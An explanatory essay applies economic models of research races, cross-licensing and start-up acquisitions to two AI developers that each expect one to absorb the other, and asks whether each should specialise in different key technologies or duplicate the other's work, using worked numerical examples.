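# Specialising in a race between AI developers when one expects to be absorbed by the other

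## The question: what to research when a rival may take you over

Two companies are each trying to build an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system. The system needs two research results, A and B, that nobody has yet. Each company can start with A or B. Each expects that one of them will end up with both results by buying the other, merging with it or stealing from it. Neither knows for certain which company that will be. What should each company research in the meantime?

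A company that expects to finish alone has to produce both A and B. If it instead expects one company to end up with all the results, it only needs someone to produce each, so it may care less about which laboratory produces which. It may care more, though, if the price it gets depends on what it has produced. The forum post *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?* shows why some people expect companies to combine. It predicted that the number of major AI companies would fall from about a dozen to two or three within two years, arguing that scale decides nearly everything and that the giants can easily steal what smaller firms invent. One reply suggested that a company successful enough to justify a $200 billion training system might also be able to pay for it without a partner.

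### The terms

In a research race, several developers, whether companies or state projects, try to reach the same result first. The developer with more research capacity is the leader, and the one with less is the follower. The arrival date is when the first complete system exists.

Economists have modelled such races since the late 1970s. In the early models, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm makes a single investment choice, and the models relate market structure to the intensity and speed of research. In later models, firms watch each other's progress, leapfrog each other, or become discouraged when they fall behind. Once the goal has parts, firms must also choose which part to work on. One such part is a key technology, a research result without which nobody can build the final system.

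Technologies are complementary if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022) applies this test to new products and new production processes, comparing the effect of having both with the sum of their separate effects. Key technologies are the extreme case, because nothing can be built with A alone.

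*A Cross-licensing System Discourages R&D Investments in Completely Complementary Technologies* (Okamura, Shinkai and Tanaka, 2002) models two firms that each invest in two technologies, A and B. Each attempt succeeds or fails by chance, and no firm can sell anything without both technologies. If one firm gets both and its rival doesn't, it becomes a monopolist and refuses to license. If one firm has only A and the other only B, they swap licences and both sell, so each enters the market despite having failed to develop one of the technologies. In this model, the prospect of a swap leads both firms to spend less on research. The paper builds on *Cross licensing of complementary technologies* (Fershtman and Kamien, 1992), in which firms can license after a first round of research or go on racing. Unlike a takeover, a swap of licences leaves two firms in business.

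Specialisation means working on a key technology that the rival is not working on. Duplication means that two developers separately produce the same result. The title of one forum post, *We're quite lucky that labs are building AI in pretty much the same way*, implies that AI developers already duplicate each other a great deal. The post's example is that everyone uses transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models. A second copy of a technology adds little for developers that will later combine, but a second attempt to develop it has some value as insurance in case the first fails.

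A spillover is the part of one developer's research that benefits a rival without payment. *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (2019) describes the usual mechanism: once one firm has a technology, others can acquire it more easily, for instance by learning from the innovator's advances. The paper also mentions a model by Bessen and Maskin in which the more firms invest, the likelier it is that one succeeds, and once one has succeeded, the rest can copy it.

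An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. If the leader works on A and the follower works on B, that split is an equilibrium as long as neither would do better by switching. The opposite split, with the leader on B and the follower on A, may well be an equilibrium too, and two developers that don't talk to each other could have trouble settling on the same one.

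### How one developer absorbs another

Absorption means that one developer gains control or use of another's results, staff or computers. The developer that ends up with the combined results is the absorber. There are five main routes:

- One developer buys the other outright.
- One developer hires the people who did the research and pays their old employer for a licence to the technology, without buying the company.
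- A developer promises in advance that it will stop competing and assist a rival that gets close to the goal.
- A state orders two projects to merge, or puts both under one management.
- A rival or a foreign state steals the results, for example by copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system.

The routes deliver different things. Pharmaceutical companies face a similar choice, and *Licensing and Innovation Regimes in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2026) separates licensing a single project from acquiring the firm behind it, since the acquirer also gets the whole pipeline and the scientific capabilities. A thief gets the files and has to supply the skill itself. It may still get quite far: Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, hold that AI companies cannot prevent state actors from stealing their models at current levels of cybersecurity.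 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.)

The routes also differ in what the absorbed developer has afterwards. Its stake is whatever it still receives if its rival wins, such as cash, shares, influence or safety. A sale normally leaves the seller with a stake. Theft leaves the victim with its own copy of the results but no payment. What a developer has after a forced merger depends on the state that orders it.

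### Three meanings of a zero-sum race

Whether a follower has any reason to help the leader depends on what it would lose if the leader won. People who call the AI race "zero-sum" can mean any of three things.

They may mean that there is a single prize and only one party gets it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game that comes from earlier work by Domingos and Han. Two companies make progress over at least five rounds, nine on average, and the one further ahead at the end wins 100. The loser gets none of the 100 but keeps everything it earned on the way. It can finish richer than the winner, because only the winner then faces a random draw in which it can lose both the prize and its earnings.

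Or they may mean that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in poker. This is the strict, mathematical definition. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) are rivals, but their game doesn't meet this definition. A firm with capability A₁ facing a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where α > β > 0. The rival's progress lowers the firm's profit, but if both firms advance by one unit, both profits are multiplied by exp(α − β), which is greater than one.

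The remaining meaning is that the loser is ruined. The argument for this usually relies on a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a contest over AI is only a race if it ends in something like this, because a race needs a defined finish (there is no GDP race, as they put it) and because losers who can't be dominated may catch up later. They present the view they oppose as a table of payoffs for two states. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does. But even this reconstruction of the case for racing doesn't describe a zero-sum game, because both states prefer 3 each to 2 each, and two players in a strictly zero-sum game never agree that one outcome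 is better than another.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from before GPT-5, questions whether losing an AI race would be ruinous. It argues that nobody who lost the "race" for electricity, cars or computers suffered much, and that every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, whereas being two years behind in AI means having somewhat worse AI. On this argument, the loser is in serious trouble only if AI begins to improve itself without limit beyond some threshold. However, in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a simulation study from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies and finds that a lead can become essentially permanent without such a threshold, because deploying AI yields data and profits that can be used to improve the AI and buy more hardware. In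 other runs, imitation erodes the lead. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that people can deploy it reliably, so the results show that lasting dominance is possible but give little indication of how likely it is.

Ruin for the loser is also different from ruin for everybody. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) keeps the prize and the disaster apart in its formula for the payoff of the first developer to deploy AGI:

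(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

V is the economic value of the system, S is the second developer's share of the market, π is the probability that the system does what its makers intend, D is the loss from a global catastrophe if it doesn't, and I is the investment. Setting S near zero makes this a race for a single prize. The whole world bears D, so rivals have a common interest in avoiding it.

### Why the difference matters for research

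Made-up numbers can show what each meaning implies for a follower. Suppose the leader is working on A. If the follower also works on A, the complete system arrives late, and the follower has a 20% chance of absorbing the leader. If the follower works on B instead, the system arrives early, but that chance drops to 10%.

With a single prize, the absorber gets 10 points, and both sides get 10 more if the system is early. In the strictly zero-sum race, the absorber gains 10 and the other side loses 10, whenever the system arrives. In the ruinous race, the absorber gets 10, plus 10 if the system is early, and the loser gets −100. The expected payoffs are as follows.

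| Kind of race | Follower works on A: leader / follower | Follower works on B: leader / follower | Change for the follower from choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prize | 8 / 2 | 19 / 11 | +9 |
| Strictly zero-sum | 6 / −6 | 8 / −8 | −2 |
| Loser ruined | −12 / −78 | 8 / −88 | −10 |

With a single prize, specialising halves the follower's chance of winning but still leaves it much better off, because it also benefits from getting the system sooner. Let p be the follower's chance of winning if it duplicates, q its chance if it specialises, V the value of the prize, and b the value of early arrival to each side. The follower should specialise whenever b is greater than (p − q)V. Here b is 10 and (p − q)V is 1.

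No values of p and q can produce such a result in the strictly zero-sum race. Any research choice that helps the leader hurts the follower by the same amount, so the follower has no reason to help. A bargain wouldn't change this, because the leader gains 2 from the follower's work on B and would have to give all of it to the follower to make up the follower's loss.

The ruinous race looks just as hopeless to the follower, but it isn't zero-sum. When the follower moves to B, the leader gains 20 and the follower loses 10, so the leader could compensate the follower and still profit, if the follower had any reason to believe the leader would pay. A believable promise to spare the loser would help even more, because it would remove the −100 and turn the contest into a race for a single prize.

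A sale between two companies in the same country probably comes closest to the single prize. The losing company's owners get money or shares, and its staff live in the same world as everyone else once the system exists. Two hostile states have more reason to fear ruin. The strictly zero-sum case is rare in terms of money and safety, but a founder or government that cares only about beating one particular rival will act as though the race were zero-sum.

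### Three answers and four disputes

One answer is for the follower to specialise in what the leader lacks, so that the combined developer has a complete system sooner and the follower has something worth paying for. Another is that both will do the same research, since neither can count on receiving the other's result and each still wants a chance to be the one that absorbs the other. A third is to copy the rival and hold back, letting it pay for research while saving one's own money and secrets for the bargaining.

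*IP for IP or Cash for IP* (Herbst, 2011) gives some theoretical support for specialising. In its model, firms that trade technology only for other technology concentrate their research on the areas where they are most capable. But those firms know how they will trade. A developer that only suspects a rival will absorb it is in a weaker position, and how much of the argument applies to it depends on four points.

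It is disputed whether the prospect of being bought changes what firms research at all. A laboratory may choose its projects based on what its scientists know and what its customers want, and think about buyers only once one approaches it.

Specialisation also assumes that the absorber can take B and combine it with A. If B works only with the code, machines and people that produced it, the absorber may have to redo much of the research, losing the time that the two developers saved by dividing the work.

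Whether and how the follower is compensated for being absorbed matters at least as much. A large stake in the leader's victory gives the follower a reason to speed that victory up, while a follower that expects theft has a reason to tighten security and perhaps to put off working on B until it can protect it.

The last dispute is about arrival dates and safety. Dividing the work may produce the system sooner, and the table above gives each side 10 points for an early system. If the developers would have used the extra months to make the system safe, that number could be negative, and a follower that cares about safety might then prefer the choice that delays the system most.

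## The case for specialising

Suppose technologies A and B each take 60 units of research. The leader does 6 units a month and the follower does 4. Working alone, the leader needs 20 months to finish both technologies and the follower needs 30. If the two developers never combine, the follower loses by ten months, whichever technology it starts with. These numbers are invented to show where the gain from specialising comes from, and real research is far less regular.

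### When the leader absorbs the follower

Suppose the leader absorbs the follower at the end of month 10, and both teams then work on whatever is unfinished. The leader has finished A by then. If the follower has spent the ten months on B, it has completed 40 of the 60 units of work B needs. The combined team does 10 units a month, so it finishes the remaining 20 in two months, and the system is complete at the end of month 12.

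If the follower has also worked on A, its 40 units don't help a leader that already has all 60. The combined team still has to do all of B, which takes six months, so the system is finished at month 16.

The leader alone would have finished at month 20, so the follower saves it eight months by specialising and four by duplicating. In either case, four months are saved because the leader gets the follower's people and computers. If the follower specialises, its work on B saves another four, assuming the leader can use that work without redoing any of it.

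Suppose the two developers split the gain equally and each month saved is worth 1. The follower earns 4 if it has specialised and 2 if it has duplicated. It would also earn more by specialising under any other fixed share. With a tenth of the gain, for example, it would earn 0.8 instead of 0.4. Specialising doubles the leader's half too, so the leader also wants the follower to work on B. The follower loses this incentive if the price doesn't depend on the months saved. If the leader pays a set amount for each researcher it takes on, the follower earns the same from either choice.

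How the follower is absorbed also matters. A leader that gets only the follower's results, through a licence or a theft, must finish B at its own speed of 6 units a month. The follower's 40 units of B then bring the arrival date forward from month 20 to a little after month 13, while 40 units of A would not bring it forward at all, so the whole saving comes from specialising.

The gain also depends on when the absorption happens. The table assumes that each developer moves on to the other technology as soon as it finishes its first.

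| Month of absorption | Arrival if the follower started with B | Arrival if the follower started with A | Months gained by specialising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| 15 | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

At month 5 the follower hasn't done much work, so it can't have wasted much. After month 10 the leader is working on B itself and needs the follower's version less each month. A follower that specialises therefore does best if it sells at about the time the leader finishes A.

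### Inventing for the buyer

Bryan and Hovenkamp (2020), in *Antitrust Limits on Startup Acquisitions*, model a seller in a similar position. Two established firms, a leader and a laggard, sell competing products made of many components. A start-up chooses which component to work on and how much to spend. It can then sell itself to one of the firms or license its technology to both. The overall quality of a firm's product is a weighted sum of the quality of its components:

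z = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_T x_T

Here x is the firm's quality in a component and λ is how much that component matters. Better technology for a component raises z by λ times the improvement. A start-up can therefore add little to the leader's product by working on something the leader already does well, much as the follower adds little by working on A.

In this model the leader always buys the start-up and never licenses the technology to the laggard. When the leader is far ahead, improving the laggard's product intensifies competition and lowers the two firms' combined profits, so the technology is worth most in the leader's hands and the leader can outbid its rival. A start-up that foresees this strongly favours projects that improve the leader's product, even if another project would do more for the two products combined. If the authorities block the purchase, or force the leader to license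 the technology to the laggard, the start-up gets a lower price and its bias towards the leader shrinks considerably.

This fairly directly supports the idea that a developer which expects a particular buyer will invent for that buyer. But the leader in the model also pays to keep the technology away from the laggard, so it will buy a start-up's technology that is no better than its own, as long as it is better than the laggard's. A follower in a race with a dozen developers might get a good price for a second copy of A because some third company wants it. With only two developers there is no third company, and the follower has to offer something that the leader can use. Bryan and Hovenkamp also find that the leader's willingness to pay drops abruptly once it has a monopoly, which is bad for whichever follower sells last.

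In the model, component qualities add up, so the leader can still sell a worse product without the start-up's invention, whereas an AI developer that lacks key technology B has no system at all. That should make B more valuable to the leader than any component in the model, although a leader that can develop B itself in ten months won't pay more than those ten months are worth.

### Whether the buyer stops duplicating too

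So far the leader has finished A and then turned to B, repeating the follower's work if the two haven't combined by then. A leader that expects to buy the follower might instead leave B to the follower.

Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel (2024) study this side of the problem in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*. Unlike Bryan and Hovenkamp, they let the start-up become a competitor. In their model an incumbent already has a product, and an entrant needs an innovation before it can sell anything. Exactly one of many possible research projects leads to the innovation, but nobody knows which, and some projects cost more than others. Each firm chooses which projects to pursue. Once both know the results, the incumbent can buy the entrant, and they divide the gain in fixed proportions that reflect their bargaining power.

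The paper compares this with a world in which the law forbids such purchases. The incumbent then has more reason to pursue the same projects as the entrant, because it can no longer remove a successful competitor by buying it, but its reasons for trying projects that the entrant ignores don't change. The entrant has less reason to invest because it can no longer sell itself to the incumbent. A ban therefore makes the incumbent duplicate more of the entrant's research and never raises the chance that somebody finds the innovation.

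A seller responds more to the prospect of a sale when it expects to be paid more. Letina and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler model, in which the firms choose only how much to spend. If the law forbids a sale, the entrant invests enough to have an 11.07% chance of success. If it can sell and keeps the whole gain from the deal, it raises that chance to 13.82%. If it can sell but the incumbent keeps the whole gain, the chance is 11.08%, almost the same as when a sale is forbidden. A follower that expects to have no bargaining power is in much the same position when it decides whether to pursue B.

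In the main model, however, the projects are alternative routes to a single innovation, so specialising means trying a different route in case the rival's fails. In the example with A and B, both technologies have to succeed. The effect on innovation also varies. If bringing an innovation to market costs the incumbent little, it may have stronger reasons to innovate than the entrant. The range of projects then depends on the incumbent, and a ban on purchases can leave the chance of innovation unchanged.

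### When either developer may be the absorber

A follower that sells to the leader knows which side of the deal it will be on, but two equal developers may not. Suppose each does 5 units a month and would need 24 months to finish alone. They merge at month 12, and each has an even chance of being the absorber. The absorber gets the whole prize and the other developer gets nothing.

If one developer has worked on A and the other on B, each has done 60 units by month 12, so the merged developer has both technologies and the system is complete. If both have worked on A, they have two copies of A and no B. Together they need another six months to develop B, so the system is finished at month 18.

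With a discount rate of 2% a month, a prize of 1 received after t months has a present value of 1/1.02^t, which is 0.79 at month 12 and 0.70 at month 18. Each developer has an even chance of getting the prize, so each expects about 0.39 if they have chosen different technologies and the prize arrives at month 12, and 0.35 if they have chosen the same one and it arrives at month 18.

A developer's choice of what to work on affects its payoff only if it wins. Half the time it loses and the rival takes its work. It then gets nothing, whatever it worked on, and gains nothing from having made the rival wait. If it wins, it receives the rival's work, and it would much rather receive the technology it lacks than a second copy of the one it has. Since it doesn't know in advance whether it will win, it has to prepare for winning by working on something different from its rival, even though this also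 helps the rival if the rival wins.

The gain from specialising depends on how impatient the developer is. If it discounts the future at 2% a month, getting the prize six months sooner makes the prize worth about 13% more. At half a percent a month the difference is only 3%, and a developer that doesn't mind when the prize comes has no reason to specialise. These figures also assume that specialising leaves the developer's chance of being the absorber at 50%. At the 2% rate, specialising is still worthwhile if it lowers that chance to 45%, but not if it lowers it below about 44%. This limit matters if holding one particular technology decides who absorbs whom.

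### Swapping technologies instead of merging

Fershtman and Kamien's formal model has the most similar set-up. In it, firms that don't agree on a licence after the first round of research keep racing until at least one has both technologies. Okamura and colleagues allow only one round in their version because they think information technology moves too fast for a second.

With their formulas, one can calculate how the prospect of a swap affects the value of developing A. Suppose a firm earns 9 if it sells alone and 4 if both firms sell, the ratio in a simple textbook market.

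- Take a firm that has B while its rival has only A. Without licences, developing A as well would raise the firm's profit from 0 to 9. With licences it could earn 4 by swapping, so its own version of A adds only 5.
- Take a firm that lacks B while its rival has only B. Without licences, A is worth nothing to the firm, because it still can't sell. With licences, A is worth 4, because the firm can trade it for B.

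Under the swap, a developer gains less from duplicating what its rival has and more from building what the rival lacks. This is the same incentive to specialise as in the merger example, even though neither developer absorbs the other.

Okamura and colleagues look only at outcomes in which each firm spends the same amount on A as on B, so they don't show that the firms follow this pull. The same numbers do explain why research falls in their model. The value of A falls by 4 for a firm that has B and rises by 4 for a firm that lacks it. In the equilibrium they study, each attempt is more likely to succeed than to fail, so a firm is more likely to have B than to lack it, and the fall outweighs the rise. Firms in Fershtman and Kamien's model also do less research when they can cross-license. The example rules this effect out because it assumes that the two AI developers always work at full capacity.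 Real developers might aim their research better but do less of it.

The incentive to specialise may be stronger if firms accept only technology, not cash, in return for their own, because each firm then needs technology the other wants. Herbst found that refusing cash is especially profitable when the patents are complements and when the firms are unequal. Both conditions hold for a leader and a follower that need A and B.

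### How two developers could choose differently

Each of the two equal developers wants to choose differently from the other, but has to choose without knowing what the other will do. Both face the following payoffs.

| | Rival starts with A | Rival starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer starts with A | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Developer starts with B | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The two ways of dividing the work are equally good, but the developers may both choose the same work. If each picks at random, this happens half the time and each developer's expected payoff is about 0.37, so they lose half of what they could have gained. Economists call this a coordination problem because neither developer wants to cheat the other, and the only difficulty is guessing what the other will choose.

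A developer should start with B if it thinks its rival is even slightly more likely to be working on A than on B. A job advertisement or a published paper could be enough evidence. In this simple version, the developers could also tell each other what they are working on, and neither would have a reason to lie, because misleading the rival into duplicating work would harm both equally.

They can also correct a bad start. If they discover after four months that both are working on A, and one of them switches to B, the system arrives at month 14 instead of month 18. Each month of duplication before the switch delays the system by half a month. But if both switch at once, they will again be duplicating each other's work.

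A leader and a follower should find this easier, because the leader's research is probably more visible and the follower can choose the other technology.

Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024), in *Research Joint Ventures*, find the same kind of coordination problem in a model with many research projects, only one of which will work. Two identical firms each have a limited budget and must borrow at interest to spend more. The budget can also stand for researchers' time or laboratory capacity, which AI developers in a race may run short of.

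To illustrate the model, suppose each firm earns 2 if neither finds the innovation and 4 if both do. If only one finds it, that firm earns 7 and the other earns 1. Finding it is worth 5 to a firm whose rival fails (7 instead of 2) and 3 to a firm whose rival succeeds (4 instead of 1). A firm using its own money will therefore try a project the rival ignores if the project's cost, divided by its chance of being the right one, is at most 5. The limit is 3 if the rival is also trying the project. If the firms have to borrow at 50% interest, these limits fall to 3.33 and 2.

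The competing firms therefore both try every project that costs less than 2. They divide up the projects that cost between 2 and 3.33, with only one firm trying each, and neither tries anything more expensive. Any division of these middling projects is an equilibrium, so the model doesn't determine which firm takes which.

The paper suggests how the firms might settle on one equilibrium, and the result is discouraging for a follower that hopes to specialise. If one firm can borrow slightly more cheaply, then in the "risk-dominant" equilibrium (the safest one for firms that are unsure of each other), that firm tries all the cheap and middling projects, while the other tries only the cheap ones. The weaker firm therefore only duplicates the stronger one's work. However, the firms in this model don't expect to merge, so the weaker firm gets nothing for filling gaps in the stronger one's research.

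In a joint venture, the two firms pool their budgets, try each project only once and both receive the innovation, but they still compete for customers. In the example, success raises their joint profit from 4 to 8, so the venture will pay up to 4 for a project if it can use its own money, whereas the separate firms stopped at 3.33. If the pooled budget is large enough, the venture tries more projects than the two rivals did, without spending more in total, because it doesn't pay for any project twice.

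With interest at 10% instead of 50%, the separate firms would have gone up to about 4.55, and the venture would have narrowed the search. In this example, the venture widens the search only if the interest rate is above 25%. Brunner and colleagues find that a venture always widens the search when competition for customers is soft. When competition is stronger, it does so only if credit is expensive and the pooled budget is large enough. This is because a firm that succeeds alone can take business from its rival and will pay a lot for that chance, which members of a venture have given up.

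Two AI developers that merely expect to combine fall between the rivals and the joint venture. They have a reason to avoid duplicating work, but they haven't agreed on who does what, and only one of them will own the result. The joint-venture model gives an idea of what such an agreement is worth, but it doesn't show that developers expecting a merger would act as if they had one.

### Why starting with the other technology can be free

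Mergers often fall through, and a developer that has planned for one may have to finish alone. If it has only changed the order of its research, it has lost no time. One of the equal developers needs 12 months for A and 12 for B, so it finishes at month 24 whichever it does first. The follower in the earlier example likewise finishes at month 30 in either case.

A developer therefore doesn't have to be confident of a merger to start with the technology its rival is neglecting. If the two merge at month 12, the system arrives six months sooner than it would have with duplication. Without a merger, the developer finishes on the same date whichever technology it starts with. Even a 10% chance of a merger is enough to justify this choice, although the expected gain is then only about 0.004 of the prize.

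The developer can freely choose whether to do A or B first only under certain conditions. B must not depend on A, and A must not bring in money that the developer needs to pay for B. Most importantly, the developer must still be able to do A after finishing B.

Suppose one of the equal developers hires only specialists in B and can never produce A. If the merger happens, it expects 0.39, as before. If it doesn't, the developer never completes a system and gets nothing. Had it duplicated its rival's work and kept the ability to do both, it would have expected 0.35 with a merger. Without one, it would have had an even chance at a prize at month 24, worth about 0.31 today. Let m be the probability of a merger. The permanent specialist does better only if

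0.39m > 0.35m + 0.31(1 − m)

which requires m to be greater than about 0.88. So a developer can reasonably start with B on the slightest chance of a merger, but it should give up A for good only if it is nearly certain of one.

A smaller loss of skill can also lose a developer the race. If neglecting A means that the developer needs one extra month for it, the developer finishes at month 25 and loses to a rival that finishes at month 24. The follower in the unequal race has much less to lose. It was going to finish ten months after the leader anyway, so by giving up A it loses only its chance of winning if the leader is delayed, along with some bargaining power if the leader knows the follower can no longer finish alone. Permanent specialisation is therefore a more natural choice for a follower far behind than for a developer that could still win.

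These calculations all assume that A and B are equally hard to develop and equally useful to hold. *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects* (Choi and Gerlach, 2014) drops the assumption of equal difficulty. In its model, a firm with a patent on one technology can demand payment from a rival that has developed the other, and the reward does not depend on how hard the patented technology was to develop. Both firms therefore pursue the easier one.

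## The case that rivals will duplicate each other's research

In Choi and Gerlach's model, both firms pursue the easier of two technologies. Two developers could also both pursue A when A and B are equally hard, if having A gives a developer a better chance of taking over the other. For example, A might already earn money, while B is useless until the whole system exists. The developer with A could then raise capital and offer to buy the developer with B, which could only wait for an offer.

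### When A decides who absorbs whom

The two equal developers from the previous section merge at month 12. They have a complete system immediately if they divided the work, but not until month 18 if both worked on A. So far, we have assumed that each has an even chance of absorbing the other and taking the whole prize. Suppose instead that a developer with A has a probability q, greater than one half, of absorbing a rival that has only B. If both have A, the chance is still even.

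Let V₁₂ be the present value of a prize at month 12 and V₁₈ the present value of the same prize at month 18. The developer working on B expects (1 − q)V₁₂. If it switches to A, it expects V₁₈/2, because the system comes later but its odds are even again. It therefore switches when V₁₈/2 is greater than (1 − q)V₁₂, which is the same as

q > 1 − V₁₈/(2V₁₂)

At a discount rate of 2% a month, V₁₈ is about 89% of V₁₂, so the developer abandons B once q exceeds about 56%. At 10% a month the threshold is about 72%, but a developer that impatient values a prize less than a third as much if it comes a year later. At 0.5% a month the threshold is only about 51.5%. Patience therefore works against specialising here, because a developer that doesn't much mind waiting six months has almost no reason to accept slightly worse odds to avoid the wait.

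Above the threshold, A is the better choice whatever the rival does. The formula covers the case in which the rival is on A. If the rival is on B, a developer that chooses A gets an early system and better than even odds, whereas by joining the rival on B it would get a late system and even odds. With q at 60% and a discount rate of 2%, each developer faces these payoffs:

| | Rival starts with A | Rival starts with B |
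|---|---|---|
| Developer starts with A | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Developer starts with B | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Both developers choose A and expect 0.35 each, or 0.70 together. Dividing the work would have raised their combined expectation to 0.79. This differs from the coordination problem in the previous section, where each developer was happy to do whatever the other had left. Here they duplicate each other's work even though each knows what the other will do.

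Duplication becomes more likely even before q reaches the threshold. When q is 53%, each developer would still accept B if it were sure that its rival was working on A, but would rather be the one with A. If neither can tell what the other has chosen, there is an equilibrium in which each picks A with a probability of about 77%. They then do the same work about 64% of the time, compared with half the time when A and B were equally useful to hold.

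A side payment would solve the problem if both developers could rely on it. When q is 60%, a developer that takes B instead of A gives up 0.035, and its rival gains 0.123. If the rival pays it any amount between these two, both are better off than if they duplicate each other's research. They would still have to agree on who takes B, but they could toss a coin.

The payment has to be binding because the developer with A has no reason to pay once its rival has spent a year on B. One way to do this is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. If q is 60%, a share of about 22% is enough to make B acceptable. Even a developer that was certain to lose would work on B for 45% of the prize, because its alternative is an even chance at a prize that comes six months later. Two companies could write such a contract if competition law allowed it, but two hostile states would have nobody to enforce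 it.

### Payment for leaving the market

Under the assumptions so far, the developers earn nothing until the system is complete. But if A supports a product before then, a second developer with A takes customers from the first. The first may then pay to end the competition, even though it has no technical use for a second version of A.

Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, describes this as a kind of blackmail. A new firm enters a market and threatens to keep prices low, and the incumbent buys it to end the threat. The prospect of a sale can make entry profitable when it would otherwise lose money.

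In a worked example from Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Entry* (1999), an incumbent serves a market alone and can produce 40 units. An entrant can build capacity for 30 units at a cost of 300. If it does, the two firms sell 30 units each, and each earns 299 before the cost of its capacity. The entrant therefore loses 1, so it stays out if it has no hope of being bought out.

An incumbent that bought the entrant would cut output, raise the price and earn 1,424, whereas the two firms earn 598 between them as rivals. The purchase is therefore worth the difference, 826. If the firms split that gain equally, the incumbent pays the entrant 299 for the revenue the entrant gives up, plus 413 as its half of the gain. The entrant receives 712 in total, in return for the 300 it spent.

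The incumbent can't prevent this by announcing that it will never buy, because the entrant knows that once it has built its capacity, the incumbent will profit more from buying than from fighting. Building more capacity as a deterrent doesn't help either, because the price stays at 712. In equilibrium each firm builds 30 units, and the merged firm uses only 45 of the 60. Total profits are 175 lower than they would be if nobody could enter, but customers gain 212.5 because the merged firm sells more than the incumbent would have sold alone. The idle capacity therefore doesn't make society as a whole worse off in this example.

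A second version of A is much like the idle 15 units of factory capacity. It costs money to produce, and the buyer doesn't need it. Its owner can sell it only because it hurts the buyer while someone else owns it.

This weakens one conclusion of the previous section, that with only two developers the follower has to offer something the leader can use. That is true as long as neither has anything to sell. In the unequal race, the follower earned 4 by specialising and 2 by duplicating. Suppose that its version of A, though unfinished, is good enough for a competing product. If the two developers would gain more than 4 by ending that competition, the follower's half of the gain is more than the 2 it gives up by duplicating. The follower then does better by copying the leader's work, even if this delays the combined system.

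There is some evidence that companies buy rivals to get rid of them. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) found that buyers in the pharmaceutical industry were less likely to continue an acquired drug project if it overlapped with their own products, particularly if they faced weak competition or their patents still had long to run. The paper conservatively estimates that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the purchases in its sample were "killer acquisitions", made solely to end the target's project and prevent future competition. The estimate leaves out purchases in which this was only one of several motives. Still, a follower that duplicates the leader's work purely to be a nuisance is relying on a fairly uncommon kind of buyer.

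A developer that duplicates its rival's research in the hope of being bought out is also counting on being the only one to try it. Rasmusen points out that buying one entrant does the incumbent little good if others are waiting to enter, so the incumbent will pay only a small price, which discourages anyone from going first. Having several incumbents can also discourage entry for buyout. The strategy therefore suits a race between two large, well-protected developers much better than a race among a dozen companies.

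Customers can also undermine the plan. *Kill Zone* deals with markets such as digital platforms, where switching is difficult and a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Customers who expect the incumbent to absorb a new platform have less reason to move to it early, so the platform attracts fewer users and founding it becomes less rewarding. The paper supports this with data on changes in venture capital investment after major acquisitions by Facebook and Google. This is less of a problem for a follower whose product customers can try and drop in an afternoon than for one whose customers must rebuild their software around its product.

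Over time, purchases may also change who can challenge the leader. *Acquisitions, Innovation and the Entrenchment of Monopoly* (2026) models inventors who can sell to an incumbent or refuse and compete for its position. In the model, the prospect of a sale always encourages invention in the short run. But if the incumbent's dominance depends on its past activity, each purchase strengthens that dominance and may reduce invention later.

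### How close to the buyer to work

A follower can choose how far its work departs from the leader's, anywhere from an exact copy to something unrelated. Callander, Lambert and Matouschek, in *Innovation on Rugged Technological Landscapes*, describe the usual trade-off. A firm can leap into territory where it has few competitors, or enter a niche inside the existing market, where it may understand the opportunities better but competes more directly.

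Matouschek and Callander (2021) argue in *The Novelty of Innovation* that the prospect of a sale pushes entrants towards more familiar technologies. They define novelty as difference from what came before, and the more novel an innovation is, the less certain its outcome. Without acquisitions, entrants choose more novel technologies than incumbents do, but they choose less novel ones if the incumbent can buy them after they have innovated. An entrant that can be bought earns more from innovating, but it is less adventurous because it tries to be as valuable as possible to the incumbent.

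This claim is weaker than the claim that entrants will copy. The buyer may still lack a less novel technology, as it lacks B in the example, and Bryan and Hovenkamp's start-ups likewise worked on whatever improved the leader's product. Matouschek and Callander's result does imply that a follower expecting a sale will probably avoid research whose usefulness to the leader is hardest to predict. If B is an unproven idea and A is a familiar one, the follower may choose A for that reason alone.

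*Dynamic merger policy and pre-merger product choice by an entrant* (Gilbert and Katz, 2022) also lets an entrant choose how much its product differs from the incumbent's. Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova discuss this model alongside their own. They conclude from it that a competition authority looking only at prices after a merger will overlook how the prospect of merging affected the entrant's earlier choice between imitating the incumbent and introducing something new.

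*How Do Start-up Acquisitions Affect the Direction of Innovation?* (Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova, 2021) models how the prospect of being bought affects a start-up's choice of research, and finds that the effect can go either way. The start-up divides a fixed budget, or a fixed number of scientists, between two projects. The rival project aims to beat the incumbent's product, and the non-rival project serves a separate market. If the rival project fails, the start-up still enters the incumbent's market with a product of equal quality. The two firms bargain over a purchase once the results are known. The start-up receives what it would have earned independently plus a share of whatever the purchase adds to their joint profits.

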